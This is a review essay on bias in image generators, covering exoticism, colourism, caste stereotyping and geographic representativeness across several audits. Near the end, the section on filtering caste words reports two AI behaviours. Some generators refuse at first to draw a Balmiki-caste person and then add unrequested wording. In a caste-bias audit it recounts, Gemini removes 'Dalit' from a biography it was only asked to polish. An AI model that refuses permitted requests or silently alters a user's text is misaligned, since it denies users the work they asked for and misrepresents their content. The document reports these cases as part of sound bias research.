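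Some mistakes were visible only to people who knew the culture. Siu Yan Ho, who researches Chinese food at Hong Kong Baptist University, pointed out that Midjourney often put three chopsticks beside a meal. An odd number of chopsticks is considered very unlucky in China.

### Stereotypes that survive a change of prompt

A user who dislikes the turban could ask for something else. In *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm While Representing Non-western Cultures*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024) let 25 Indian participants try this in five focus groups in late 2023. Participants wrote down prompts, and the researchers ran the most common ones in Stable Diffusion 2.1 while everyone watched. Participants could then propose follow-ups. Each prompt produced four pictures.

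The researchers coded the transcripts line by line, labelling each remark and building categories from the labels. Many remarks fitted five harms listed in earlier work: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and poor quality of service. The researchers also added two new categories, exoticism and cultural misappropriation. They define exoticism as the "overamplification or overrepresentation of specific features" of a culture, which often makes the depiction less accurate. They use cultural misappropriation to mean that details from one culture or region appear where they don't belong.

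Clothing gave the clearest examples of exoticism. In pictures of a "Middle class Indian family", every woman wore a sari. The groups then asked for "Indian people in Western attire", and the women still mostly wore saris. "Indian women in Suits" produced only saris, which are wrong even if "suit" is read in its other Indian sense, a tunic with loose trousers. "Indian woman from South Bombay" returned the same village women as "Indian woman", although South Bombay is one of the richest districts in the country. "Indian people in America" appeared among grassland and buildings that participants recognised as Indian.

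The examples of misappropriation were subtler. Each picture of an "Indian breakfast" combined dishes from several regions on one plate. Women who looked north Indian wore southern saris, and southern silk was draped in a northern style. Dancers had the posture of Odissi, a classical dance from eastern India, but wore their head ornaments above the forehead instead of towards the back.

One participant said an ordinary Google search represented India better than these pictures did. If so, a shortage of suitable photographs online cannot fully explain the generated pictures' poorer representation.

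The study gives no rates, and some of its findings could simply reflect the tendency of image generators of that period to ignore part of a prompt, whatever the subject. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* (2025) describes almost the opposite failure in Stable Diffusion. When asked for a nurse, the model typically produced a white nurse in a spotless hospital, and adding "Indian" changed the face but barely changed the background. Perhaps the term with the stronger visual association dominates the image, so that "nurse" overrode "Indian" in one study and "Indian woman" overrode "suits" in the other.

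### Exoticism in thirteen countries

In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) looked for the same persistence on a larger scale. They chose 13 countries that they class as Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, and compared them with the United States, Britain and Australia. Their prompts described a person from one of these countries at home, at work, cooking, buying groceries, hiking, or playing tennis, golf or football. For each prompt, such as "Person from Libya getting groceries", they generated 25 pictures with Stable Diffusion, plus a few with DALL·E 3 for comparison.

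They then measured how closely these pictures resembled the ones for "Person from Libya" alone. A high score means that adding the activity changed the picture little. The three rich countries averaged 0.40 and the other 13 averaged 0.74, with no overlap between the groups. Among the 13, Colombia scored lowest at 0.63, India scored 0.70, and Papua New Guinea scored highest at 0.88. In the pictures, Americans played golf in polo shirts and cooked in aprons. Mexicans wore sombreros for football, cooking and office work, and Papua New Guineans bought groceries shirtless in face paint.

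The gap is large, but two features of the design probably widen it. The researchers picked the three rich countries because earlier work had placed them closest to the default person, so the result may not hold for Japan, Norway or Switzerland. The score also falls when the baseline pictures differ from one another, and Ghosh and Caliskan had found that American ones do. The American score of 0.36 may therefore partly reflect general variety rather than clothes that suit the activity. Comparing the baseline pictures with one another would separate the two effects.

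Descriptions of the pictures depend on who is looking. In the full version of their paper, Ghosh and colleagues describe Egyptians cooking in the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, but in the conference version they call the same headgear a turban. Some Egyptians do wear turbans, whereas the nemes went out of use about two thousand years ago, so the picture is more absurd if the headgear is a nemes. The researchers all grew up in India and invite readers to form their own interpretations. Ratings from Egyptians would be better evidence.

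The paper's most useful result concerns Indigenous people in rich countries. When the researchers added "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians, the generator showed people in feathered headgear and ornaments for every activity. When prompts mentioned caps, Americans wore baseball caps, but Indigenous Americans still wore feathers. At work, Australians and Americans sat at desks, while Indigenous Australians and Americans handled sticks in the countryside. For people "in Parliament", the generator showed Americans in an official chamber and Indigenous Americans around a fire. The contrasts are stark, but this part rests on the researchers' reading of the pictures rather than on similarity scores.

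This result shows that living in a wealthy country does not protect everyone from being stereotyped. Together with the 2023 finding about Oceania, it means that image generators leave Indigenous Australians out when the prompt is "a person from Australia" and show them in stereotypical costume when the prompt names them.

Pictures of groups within India also showed stereotypes. Prompts for Dalits produced poorer surroundings than prompts for Brahmins, the highest caste. A Muslim surgeon and a Muslim bowler in the national cricket team both wore religious skullcaps, while a Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap. People from the north-eastern states repeatedly appeared in red, which the researchers could not explain. Most of these examples are single pictures from sets of 25, so they illustrate a pattern but don't establish how common it is.

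### Income and skin tone in portraits of workers

Colourism is unequal treatment by skin tone, and it occurs within ethnic groups as well as between them. Sociologists have linked darker skin to lower earnings and less schooling, even after allowing for race and family background. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) tested whether generated images show the same association when a prompt mentions income, using generators much newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1.

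One study took 210 occupations from the International Labour Organization's classification and gave some of them local titles, such as "boda boda driver" for an East African motorcycle taxi driver. Each prompt asked for a government identity card portrait of a worker "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". A stricter version of each also asked for a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup. Running these four prompts for each occupation in three commercial generators produced 2,515 usable portraits.

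GPT-5 mini, a model that can read images, then scored every face on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). In a trial on photographs of real people, its scores had been off by an average of 0.93 levels, compared with 1.46 for 60 human volunteers. The table gives Maurya and colleagues' results.

| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Portraits at levels 1–5, high income | Portraits at levels 1–5, low income |
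|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 100% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 Image-mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 91.4% | 65.0% |

All three generators drew mostly light-skinned people by default, at either income level. Mentioning a low income shifted the faces towards darker skin. For GPT-5 Image-mini, the shift was 1.8 times the typical spread of skin tones at a given income level. The stricter prompts may have narrowed this gap slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Since those prompts removed most of the scenery, the gap does not seem to be a by-product of drawing poor people in dingy places.

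The local job titles do not distort the comparison, because every occupation appeared at both income levels. However, the scoring might distort it. If GPT-5 mini systematically scored dimly lit faces as darker, for example, the error would not average out over hundreds of portraits, and the trial used real photographs instead of generated ones.

The study's prompts did not name countries, so it has no results for particular ones, and a generator could produce the gap in two ways. It could draw a poor driver as a darker member of the same population, which is colourism in the narrow sense. Or it could draw the rich driver as European and the poor one as South Asian or African, which is an ethnic stereotype. Prompts for "an Indian accountant" at two income levels would distinguish the two. One participant in the 2024 focus groups noticed darker complexions for a "Poor Indian family" than for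 richer ones, but was commenting on a few pictures from an older model. All the study's prompts were in English, and Maurya and colleagues warn that Hindi wording could bring in caste as well as income.

*Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions of anesthesia* (2026) examined four generators' pictures of staff in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care. Light-skinned men predominated in nearly every role, and those shown as leaders looked the most alike.

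### African doctors and white children

Photographs of global health work often show a white doctor or volunteer helping suffering Black children, which critics call the "white saviour" image. In 2023 the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev, working with Koen Peeters Grietens and Patricia Kingori, tried to make Midjourney 5.1 reverse this image. According to the Ethox Centre at Oxford, they asked for pictures of Black African doctors or traditional healers giving medicine, vaccines or care to sick white children.

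NPR's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports Alenichev's counts. Across more than 350 pictures, the children were almost always Black, and the doctors were white in 22. Of 152 pictures of African healers, 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints. Only one picture in the experiment showed a Black figure caring for a white child, and that child was shirtless and wore several bead necklaces.

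Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but it failed when a prompt asked for both. Alenichev says he was not designing a rigorous study. Generators at the time often mixed up the features of two people in one picture, and the experiment did not control for this. A request for a doctor in a red coat with a child in a green one might have gone wrong too. But random mixing would have produced white doctors about as often as Black children. Instead, the children were Black in nearly every picture, while white doctors, who fit the white saviour stereotype, appeared in only roughly 6%. This difference suggests that Midjourney had learned to associate Black children with Africa and illness.

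In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) gave Midjourney 5.1 the prompt "doctors help children in Africa", and one result showed an elephant in the doctor's place. They argue that such pictures should surprise nobody, and trace them to colonial imagery, safari tourism, films like *The Lion King* and decades of charity photographs. In a debate that Sadki (2026) describes, Alenichev added that organisations give photographers written briefs, often in "quite charged language", which work much like prompts. Comparing real briefs with the resulting photographs would be a good test of this.

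They conclude that correcting the datasets and algorithms would be a short-term comfort that leaves the real photographs and their history unchanged. Their argument plausibly explains where the stereotype comes from, but it is weaker as a case against corrections. A user who wants a picture of a Black doctor with a white child needs a generator that can draw one, whether or not charity photography changes. The test also dates from 2023, so it is poor evidence of how current generators handle the same request.

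In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues tested AI captioning software, which describes pictures in words. They gave it archival photographs of "human zoos", the exhibitions of colonised people that Europeans and Americans staged from the 1870s to the 1930s. The study concerns how software interprets colonial photographs, so it is not evidence about what image generators produce.

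### Aid agencies as users

Aid agencies began using generated pictures early. The World Health Organization confirmed to NPR that it had used Midjourney for an anti-tobacco campaign. One picture showed a Black child in dirty clothes in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve." Others showed children of other ethnicities. In 2023 the Dutch branch of Plan International, a children's charity, made a video against child marriage that included a generated image of a girl with a black eye.

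Down (2025), in *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*, reports that Alenichev had collected more than 100 generated pictures of extreme poverty from social media campaigns by charities and individuals. "Poverty porn" is an established insult for pictures that exploit suffering to attract attention or money, and Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025), in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, apply it to generated pictures. Stock-photo sites also sell such pictures. Adobe charged about £60 for one whose caption described a white volunteer treating Black children in an African village. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, points out that sellers label these pictures as AI, so buyers know they are generated.

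Agencies have practical reasons to use generated images. They don't need to obtain a child's consent or protect the child's privacy, and they avoid hiring a photographer, which can cost thousands of dollars. Plan International defended its generated video as a way to protect real girls, but by 2025 it had adopted guidance against using AI to depict individual children. The United Nations removed a video with generated re-enactments of wartime sexual violence after *The Guardian* asked about it.

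These cases are evidence of what people want from image generators rather than what the generators produce by default. Whoever made the picture of the village volunteer may well have asked for exactly that. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, told Down that a stock-photo site can do little if customers want such images. Nobody has measured how common they are. Alenichev warns that they could still affect later defaults if developers collect them from the web as training data.

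### Which pictures would have been fair

Some of the differences in these pictures reflect real ones. Most Indians are Hindu, nearly 65% of Indians lived in rural areas at the last count, and darker-skinned people earn less on average in many societies. Whether these facts justify a generator's output depends on the benchmark, the set of pictures that an audit treats as fair. Audits rarely state their benchmark, but readers can infer it from what they measure and criticize.

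| Audit | Implied benchmark | What real differences could excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and Caliskan | Actual frequencies in the world's population | Little, since light-skinned Western men are under a quarter of humanity |
| Rest of World | Actual frequencies within each country | A Hindu majority, but not 99 men in 100 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | Self-description by Indians | Some of the rural scenes |
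| Ghosh and colleagues, 2025 | Equal treatment, with clothes that suit the activity in every country | Some national differences in dress |
| Maurya and colleagues | Equal shares of each skin tone at both income levels | Possibly much of the gap |
| NPR on Alenichev's test | The user's instructions | Nothing |

Realism is a weak defense when the pictures all look alike. If 65% of Indians live in the countryside, about 35 pictures in 100 should show a town. Participants in the 2024 study reasoned in much the same way. They did not much mind village women for "Indian woman" but were annoyed when pictures of South Bombay looked the same. Failures to follow an instruction are even harder to excuse, because population statistics can't justify saris when the prompt asks for Western clothes.

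Matching pictures to actual frequencies also requires choosing a population. In Alenichev's test, Midjourney drew 148 of 150 HIV patients as Black. About two-thirds of people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so a Black majority would be accurate for the world but not for a clinic in Delhi. Naming the population in the prompt can also distort the result. BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics* reports a test of AI pictures of doctors and suggests that adding "NHS", the name of Britain's health service, may have made the generator emphasise what is distinctive about the workforce instead of its real proportions. In medicine, the figures may be missing. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (2025) recommends choosing pictures that match real patients, but acknowledges that this requires knowing who the patients are and lets in the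 chooser's own biases.

The income study is the most open to the objection that generators may only reflect real differences. An accurate generator would presumably draw poor workers somewhat darker on average, if only because poorer countries have darker-skinned populations. Maurya and colleagues did not compare the skin tone gap in their images with the gap among real workers. They state that they set no ideal distribution and that a smaller gap would not necessarily be closer to reality. Their results show that a few words about income in the prompt change skin tone a great deal, but not whether the generators exaggerate the real difference.

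People may want to depict their own society in ways that are uncommon in real life. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua wanted pictures of elegant older Africans on a fashion runway, but Midjourney kept producing people in tattered clothes. NPR reports that he got what he wanted only after giving it about 40 pictures, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows. Few elderly Nigerians model on runways, so an audit based on actual frequencies would count the pictures he wanted as unrepresentative.

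## Caste in pictures of Indians

Audits that compare nationalities treat Indians as one group, but caste ranks Indians by birth. Hindu scripture describes four ranks, or varnas: Brahmins (priests), Kshatriyas (rulers and soldiers), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Dalits, whom other Hindus long treated as untouchable and confined to work such as cleaning sewers, rank below all four. Adivasis, India's Indigenous peoples, are also outside the system and disadvantaged by it. In practice the ranks contain thousands of hereditary communities, and most people still marry within their own. South Asian Muslims and Christians have castes too. A 1955 law made practising untouchability a crime, and the government reserves public jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes, but discrimination continues.

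Indians infer caste from surnames, jobs, food and neighbourhoods, because nobody can reliably tell it from a face. The surname Sharma suggests a Brahmin, Valmiki suggests a community that other castes forced into sanitation work, and Kumar reveals very little. An image generator can learn the same associations from captions, even if no caption mentions caste.

People from upper castes seldom have to mention their caste, a privilege that Palashi Vaghela, Steven Jackson and Phoebe Sengers call "castelessness" in a 2022 study of caste in computing. Upper-caste people can present themselves as having no caste and owing their careers to merit, while others still see their Dalit colleagues as Dalits. In an image generator, castelessness would mean that the prompt "an Indian person" produced someone who looked upper-caste by default, and that caste became visible only when a prompt named a lower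 caste.

### The unmarked Indian in Stable Diffusion

Ghosh looked for this default in January 2024, using Stable Diffusion 2.1. The baseline prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person from India", and eight variants inserted a caste term, as in "a Dalit person from India". Nine more prompts added "at work" to each of these. Ghosh generated 100 pictures for each prompt and measured the average CLIP similarity between the pictures for each caste prompt and those for the matching baseline.

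| Caste term in the prompt | Similarity to "Indian person" | Similarity to "Indian person, at work" |
|---|---|---|
| High-caste | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Brahmin | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Kshatriya | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vaishya | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Low-caste | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Shudra | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Adivasi | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Dalit | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The upper four terms score higher than the lower four in both columns, and the gap widens when the person is at work. Portraits for the baseline and the higher castes mostly showed a face against a blurred or neutral background. Low-caste and Shudra people often appeared shirtless, in front of farmland or mud houses, and Adivasis wore face paint or bright neckwear. The prompt for a Dalit person produced a group of people in 81 of 100 pictures, often on what looked like a march. Blue also appeared in 81 pictures. It was the colour of a party founded by B. R. Ambedkar,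 the Dalit leader who oversaw the drafting of India's constitution, and Dalit protesters have used it since.

Roughly four in five of the "at work" pictures for the baseline and the higher castes showed someone sitting on a chair or at a desk, usually typing or writing. None of the 400 pictures for the other four terms showed anyone with a laptop or a notebook. The people in them laid bricks, stacked wood, carried sacks or water, mixed cement, spun cloth or swept streets.

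The default Indian does not perfectly match the higher castes. Only the baseline pictures had proper office backgrounds, while most of the Brahmins, Kshatriyas and Vaishyas worked in plainer, more rural rooms. Perhaps any mention of caste makes the setting more rural, because captions that mention caste tend to accompany pictures of village life.

Ghosh found that in 800 pictures of people from the oppressed castes, not one person wore a collared shirt or showed any other conventional sign of success. This counts against defending the pictures as realistic, although many people from these castes do live in villages and work on farms. Realism would not justify the default either. Agriculture employed more than half of India's workers at the 2011 census, so a generator that matched the real frequencies would not usually show "an Indian person at work" at a desk.

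### How far to trust the scores

CLIP is itself biased. Ghosh defends using it on the grounds that Stable Diffusion also relies on it, but this defence is no stronger here than in the 2023 study of "a person". The manual checks are a better answer because Ghosh restricted them to objects, colours and backgrounds that most readers would agree on, such as the presence of a laptop.

The high scores could also have a cause unrelated to caste. If the word "Vaishya" hardly ever appeared in Stable Diffusion's training data, it would have little effect on the pictures, and they would resemble the baseline. An invented word in the same place would have tested this, but Ghosh did not include that control. So the 0.71 for Vaishyas is weak evidence about the default. The comparison between "high-caste" and "low-caste" is much stronger evidence, because the two prompts differ by one very common word and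 still scored 0.77 and 0.63.

The lowest score, 0.37 for portraits of Dalits, is also hard to interpret. Dalits were the only group whose portraits turned into crowds, and a crowd differs from a portrait whoever is in it. In the "at work" pictures, where Dalits appeared one at a time, their score was 0.44, almost the same as the Adivasis' 0.46, so the crowds probably account for most of the extra distance in the portraits. Producing a protest march when asked for one Dalit is stereotyping, but the 0.37 doesn't measure how differently the generator draws an individual Dalit. Knowing how similar the baseline pictures were to one another would also help, because it would show how close 0.77 is to the highest score one could expect.

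A later study of exoticism, by Ghosh and colleagues in 2025, partly contradicts the result. They compared Brahmins and Dalits in fuller scenes. A Brahmin studying at home had a chest of drawers with a plant on it, while a Dalit sat at a small, low table in a dull room. A Brahmin professor sat in what looked like a classroom, while a Dalit professor was outdoors, with students on the ground. The Brahmin at a temple was inside it and the Dalit was outside, which matches the old custom of barring Dalits from entering. These differences agree with the earlier findings. But they describe the ordinary generated Indian as rural and poor, so "Dalit" preserves the default and "Brahmin" departs from it, the reverse of the 2024 study.

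The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. A front-facing portrait leaves little room for surroundings, whereas a picture of someone studying or teaching needs a setting. Whether the default Indian looks upper-caste may depend on how much of the scene is visible. In both studies, though, the same castes were shown in worse surroundings.

Both studies also name caste explicitly in their prompts, which few users do. Many captions containing the word "Dalit" presumably come from news about protests and violence, so a prompt containing it may mainly retrieve news photographs. Such a prompt can't show how a generator depicts someone whose caste it could only infer. *DECASTE* (2025) had already tested language models for both explicit and implicit caste bias, using surnames to test for implicit bias. Researchers applied that idea to images a year later.

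### The investigation of Sora

OpenAI has faced the same criticism. In October 2025, the journalist Nilesh Christopher reported in MIT Technology Review that caste prejudice pervades the company's models, including ChatGPT and the video generator Sora (*OpenAI è molto popolare in India*, the investigation's title in the magazine's Italian edition). India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so many people of every caste use these products.

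OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes Sora as a diffusion model, so it belonged to the same broad family as Stable Diffusion, though it was newer and made video. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on April 26, 2026, and OpenAI set September 24 as the last day for developer access. Auditors can therefore no longer rerun the test to see whether OpenAI had fixed anything, and the results don't carry over to the image models people now use in ChatGPT.

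### Names and pairs in Gemini

Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Categories of Caste* that portraits of one person can show caste only as a label. Caste also governs how people treat each other, including who may eat together, who may enter the kitchen and who leads the prayer. The researchers therefore asked for pictures of two people together and gave the generator only their names.

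The researchers compiled 16 names, partly from published lists of surnames and partly from what they knew from growing up in South Asia. Four names were typical of upper castes, four were typical of lower castes, four had surnames that occur in both, and four had no surname. Some were Muslim or Christian names. The researchers did not publish the names, because somebody could use them to identify and harm real people.

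The prompts covered six everyday activities: eating, studying, working, worshipping, being in one's neighbourhood, and living outside South Asia. Each activity had one prompt for a person alone and two for a pair. The 16 names form 120 pairs, so each activity required 256 pictures, 16 of individuals and 240 of pairs, for a total of 1,536. The researchers generated them in December 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They also considered testing DALL·E, but it cost about twice as much per picture.

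Auditors can use prompts that pair two people to make two kinds of comparison. They can keep one person fixed and change the partner, to see whether this alters how the generator draws the first person. They can also compare pairs from the same group with mixed pairs, as in the study's best example. When the prompt paired a woman who had an upper-caste name with someone who had an upper-caste Muslim name, Gemini showed them eating at one table. With the same wording but a lower-caste partner, it split the picture, showing her eating alone in a clean home and the other person eating in a shack in a village.

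Pictures of neighbourhoods showed similar contrasts. The same woman stood smiling in a clean street with flowers in bloom, doing no work. A man with a lower-caste name stood in a dirty street in worn clothes, holding a broom. In one picture he was cleaning under a banner that read "Bhangi Colony". Bhangi is the name of a caste that was confined to sanitation work, and many people use it as an insult. The general wording of the prompts didn't call for a broom, so Gemini apparently linked the name to the job.

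The worship prompt asked for two people praying, with one leading. Singh and colleagues include one picture in which the upper-caste woman leads and another in which a person without a surname leads a lower-caste partner. Brahmins traditionally lead prayers. In two other pictures with a lower-caste name, the roles were unchanged, but a small shrine in a village or street replaced the large temple. A count of who leads would have missed this difference.

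The names without surnames gave mixed results. One person appeared with a basket of fruit and another as a shopkeeper. A third, whose name was Christian, stood among boats and fishing nets on the coast of Kerala. In another picture, the same person sat on a bench in a bare classroom, whereas the upper-caste woman used an electronic device in a library. The fourth appeared in a well-equipped classroom and was not working in the neighbourhood picture.

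Hindu deities also appeared, unrequested, in the background of homes, schools and workplaces. This matches the Hindu default that the 2023 focus groups noticed, even though this generator was released two years later.

### Reading pictures without counting them

Singh and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, a method for examining how texts or pictures express and justify power. For a subset of the pictures, the first author noted how each person looked, what they were doing, who else was present and the setting. The team then grouped these notes into themes. They interpreted the results using what they call "Brahmanical normativity", the routine customs that base what each person deserves on upper-caste ideas of purity and usefulness.

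This method works well for finding details that nobody had thought to count, such as the size of a temple or whether two people share a table. It can also show that a generator can produce a given picture. A picture of a man with a broom under a caste banner is a serious failure and worth reporting even if it appears only once.

The study by Singh and colleagues can't establish how often these patterns occur, though some of its claims depend on frequency. It says the model "almost never" depicts people with ambiguous names or no surname as having the standing of a Brahmin, but gives no totals. Each pair of people appeared only once for each prompt. Image generators vary between runs, so a second run might have put the same two people at one table.

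The researchers could have counted who led the prayer in the pictures they already had. Four upper-caste and four lower-caste names make 16 mixed pairs, so the prayer prompt produced 16 pictures in which either person could lead. If caste made no difference, the upper-caste person would lead in 13 or more of them only about 1% of the time. The researchers would have needed a rule for telling the two people apart, because the sample prayer prompts do not say who should be on the left or right. Their text and captions sometimes give different names for the same picture, which suggests that this was not always easy.

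The prompts also caused some of the separation. One version of the food prompt asked for two people eating "their respective food" and told Gemini to assign each a type from a traditional Hindu list that runs from pure to impure. The comparison with the shared table is still valid, because the upper-caste pair had the same prompt, but the experiment does not show what Gemini would do if asked simply for two friends having lunch.

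A more basic problem is that the theory can fit almost any result. When a person without a surname is shown in a poor classroom, Singh and colleagues interpret the picture as denying an education that the person supposedly doesn't deserve. They interpret a good classroom for another such person as a sign of higher assigned worth. Both interpretations could be right, but first names also indicate region, religion and sex, and a Christian name from Kerala might lead to pictures of fishing boats even if caste had no effect. Likewise, the researchers think the upper-caste woman is shown eating alone to protect her ritual purity, where someone else might see an ordinary picture of a person eating at home.

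A fairer test would be to show the pictures to people who don't know the names. Viewers from several castes could guess each person's background, and the researchers could check whether the guesses matched the names more often than chance. If they did, the pictures would contain caste signals that people recognise. The research team includes people who grew up in different positions in the hierarchy. This is an advantage over Ghosh's study, since Ghosh acknowledges having a privileged caste background and perhaps missing things as a result.

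Singh and colleagues also address the objection that a generator may only be showing India as it is. They accept that discrimination is real, but argue that a picture of a Dalit sweeper presents the job as a trait of the person and leaves out those who restricted Dalits to it. Their main statistic, that Dalits make up 77% of India's manual labourers, is wrong because the article they cite is about manual scavengers, the far smaller group who clean latrines and sewers by hand. They make a better argument when they ask why nobody requests, or gets, a picture of a Brahmin cleaning a toilet. Most audits treat upper-caste pictures as the norm and measure the rest against them. An audit that prompted for a Brahmin cleaning a toilet would show whether a generator can separate caste from occupation.

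### Why better pictures of India may not help

A developer who responds to complaints about turbans and dusty streets by adding photographs of modern Indian offices, laboratories and flats to the training data may widen the gap between a model's pictures of "an Indian person" and "a Dalit person". The captions will say "Indian engineer" or "doctor in Chennai". Hardly any will mention caste, because upper-caste people have no need to mention it and many Dalit professionals would rather not risk it. Even if many of the engineers pictured are Dalit, the model will have no way to connect them with the word, which will still appear mostly beside marches and brooms. The default Indian will look more prosperous, and every country-level audit will record an improvement. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows fairly directly from how these models learn from captions.

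Ghosh suggests that Indians who use or study image generators are more likely than average to be upper-caste, so pictures that show Indians as upper-caste by default can seem correct to them. People who check whether a generator's pictures have been corrected may therefore miss this default. The 2023 focus groups support this, since only participants from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes of Dalits in depth.

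Filtering caste words would not stop generators from stereotyping by caste. While preparing their study, Singh and colleagues asked several generators to draw a person of the Balmiki (also spelled Valmiki) caste. Some refused at first, then drew the person while adding words like "dignified" and "respectful". This safeguard responded to the caste's name, but the prompts in the main experiment contained only personal names, and there the generators drew the same kind of person with a broom.

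Language models make similar associations when a prompt doesn't mention caste. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three chose upper-caste names such as Amit Sharma. When asked to name someone doing manual scavenging, Grok answered Ramesh Valmiki, while Gemini and Claude gave names with less obvious links to Dalits. The audit also asked the models to polish professional biographies. Gemini removed the word "Dalit" from one that introduced "a Dalit researcher", Claude kept it for one person and cut it for another, and Grok usually left it in. The article doesn't report how often the models gave these responses, so they are only examples of what the models can do. They matter for pictures because some image generators use a language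 model to revise the user's prompt. If the language model dropped "Dalit" to sound neutral, a user who asked for a Dalit doctor would get the default doctor instead.

Asking image generators for more variety might help, and researchers could test this by adapting a study of text. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about events in Indian lives, using prompts meant to encourage diversity, and examined the characters' caste and religion. A similar test for pictures could request a few hundred Indian weddings, with and without an instruction to vary the families' backgrounds. Viewers who know the wedding customs of many communities would need to judge the results, because caste is much harder to see in a picture than to read in a surname.

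Ghosh advises caution about the obvious remedy, labelling caste in the training data. A model that learned to recognise caste from surnames could help an employer screen out Dalit applicants, so some errors in recognising caste may protect people. Many people also have good reason not to disclose their caste to a data collector. Those best placed to contribute would be educated and fairly well-off, and Ghosh thinks it unfair to make them speak for millions of others. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate instead recommends swapping surnames in otherwise identical prompts and publishing the results, with Dalit scholars and organisations helping to design the tests. This avoids part of the danger, because an independent auditor can keep the list of names and the developer doesn't have to label anyone's caste in the training pictures.

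## Houses, cars and streets in sixteen countries

Pictures of houses, cars and roads are easier to compare across countries than pictures of people, where an audit has to account for dress, skin colour and caste at once. They also show things that portraits mostly leave out, such as whether a street is paved. In the first large audit of such pictures, people were asked whether the results looked like where they lived. Later audits compared the pictures with photographs, and subsequent ones used software to judge them.

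### Does it look like home?

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) surveyed 540 people in 27 countries about pictures of ten ordinary things: a city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. Each participant saw 80 pictures, half from DALL·E 2 and half from Stable Diffusion, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one reflected their own surroundings. Half of the pictures came from prompts that named no country, such as "high definition image of a house". The other half came from prompts that named the participant's country and asked for, say, a "typical" house there. The survey also included questions to check that participants were paying attention, such as one about apples under a picture of mangoes.

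Pictures from prompts that named no country received an average rating of 2.39. The United States (3.35) and India (3.24) were the only countries above 3, while Greece and Japan were below 2. Americans and Canadians gave DALL·E 2's houses an average of 3.95, compared with 2.09 from everyone else. Stokel-Walker (2023) noted in a Fast Company article on the study that a prompt for a flag produced the American flag.

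Naming the country raised the average to 3.49. DALL·E 2 gained 1.44 points and Stable Diffusion 0.75. The score rose by only 0.19 for Americans, whose surroundings were already close to the default, compared with 1.60 for the Japanese. Even so, 14 of the 27 countries ended up between 3 and 3.5. The country name may not account for the whole gain, since only the prompts that named a country contained the word "typical".

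When prompts named no country, DALL·E 2's pictures scored second highest in India (3.44), above the United States (3.24), which is surprising given the American houses and flags in them. The researchers found that scores rose with a country's population (correlation 0.64) and suggest that the training data contains many pictures from populous countries. Indian participants may also have rated more generously. Each person rated pictures only for their own country, so the survey cannot separate the two explanations. The gain in scores from naming a country is more reliable, because the same people gave both sets of ratings.

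The survey found no link between a country's score and its income per head, but it included few poor countries. The researchers looked for participants in 88 countries and found only one in Pakistan, two each in Bangladesh and Nigeria, and none in Sri Lanka, Egypt or Ethiopia. Fifteen of the 27 countries that remained were European.

Surveys like this are slow and expensive, so Basu, Babu and Pruthi tried using CLIP to estimate how well each picture represented a country. Given two pictures, CLIP picked the one that people found more representative 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

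### Photographs as the standard

*DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) compared generated images with real photographs instead of using raters. The team, mostly at Meta, tested five generators in May and June 2023 against GeoDE, a collection of pictures of everyday objects taken by residents of six world regions. Software converted every picture into a list of numbers that acts like a position on a map, with similar pictures close together. The researchers then drew a sphere around each real photograph that reached as far as one of its nearest neighbours.

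The realism score is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one sphere. The variety score, called coverage, is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated picture. A generator that drew the same convincing kitchen 100 times would score perfectly on realism but close to zero on coverage. A third score, computed with CLIP, checks whether the picture contains the requested object.

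When prompts named a region, the generators did worse on realism and coverage for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. "Car in Africa" produced almost only boxy SUVs in rural or desert scenes, which are rare in the real photographs. Naming a country instead of a region usually brought more variety. Version 2.1 of an open latent diffusion model, the same type as Stable Diffusion, did worse than version 1.5. Hall and colleagues suspect that extra training on attractive pictures made the newer version's images less like the real world.

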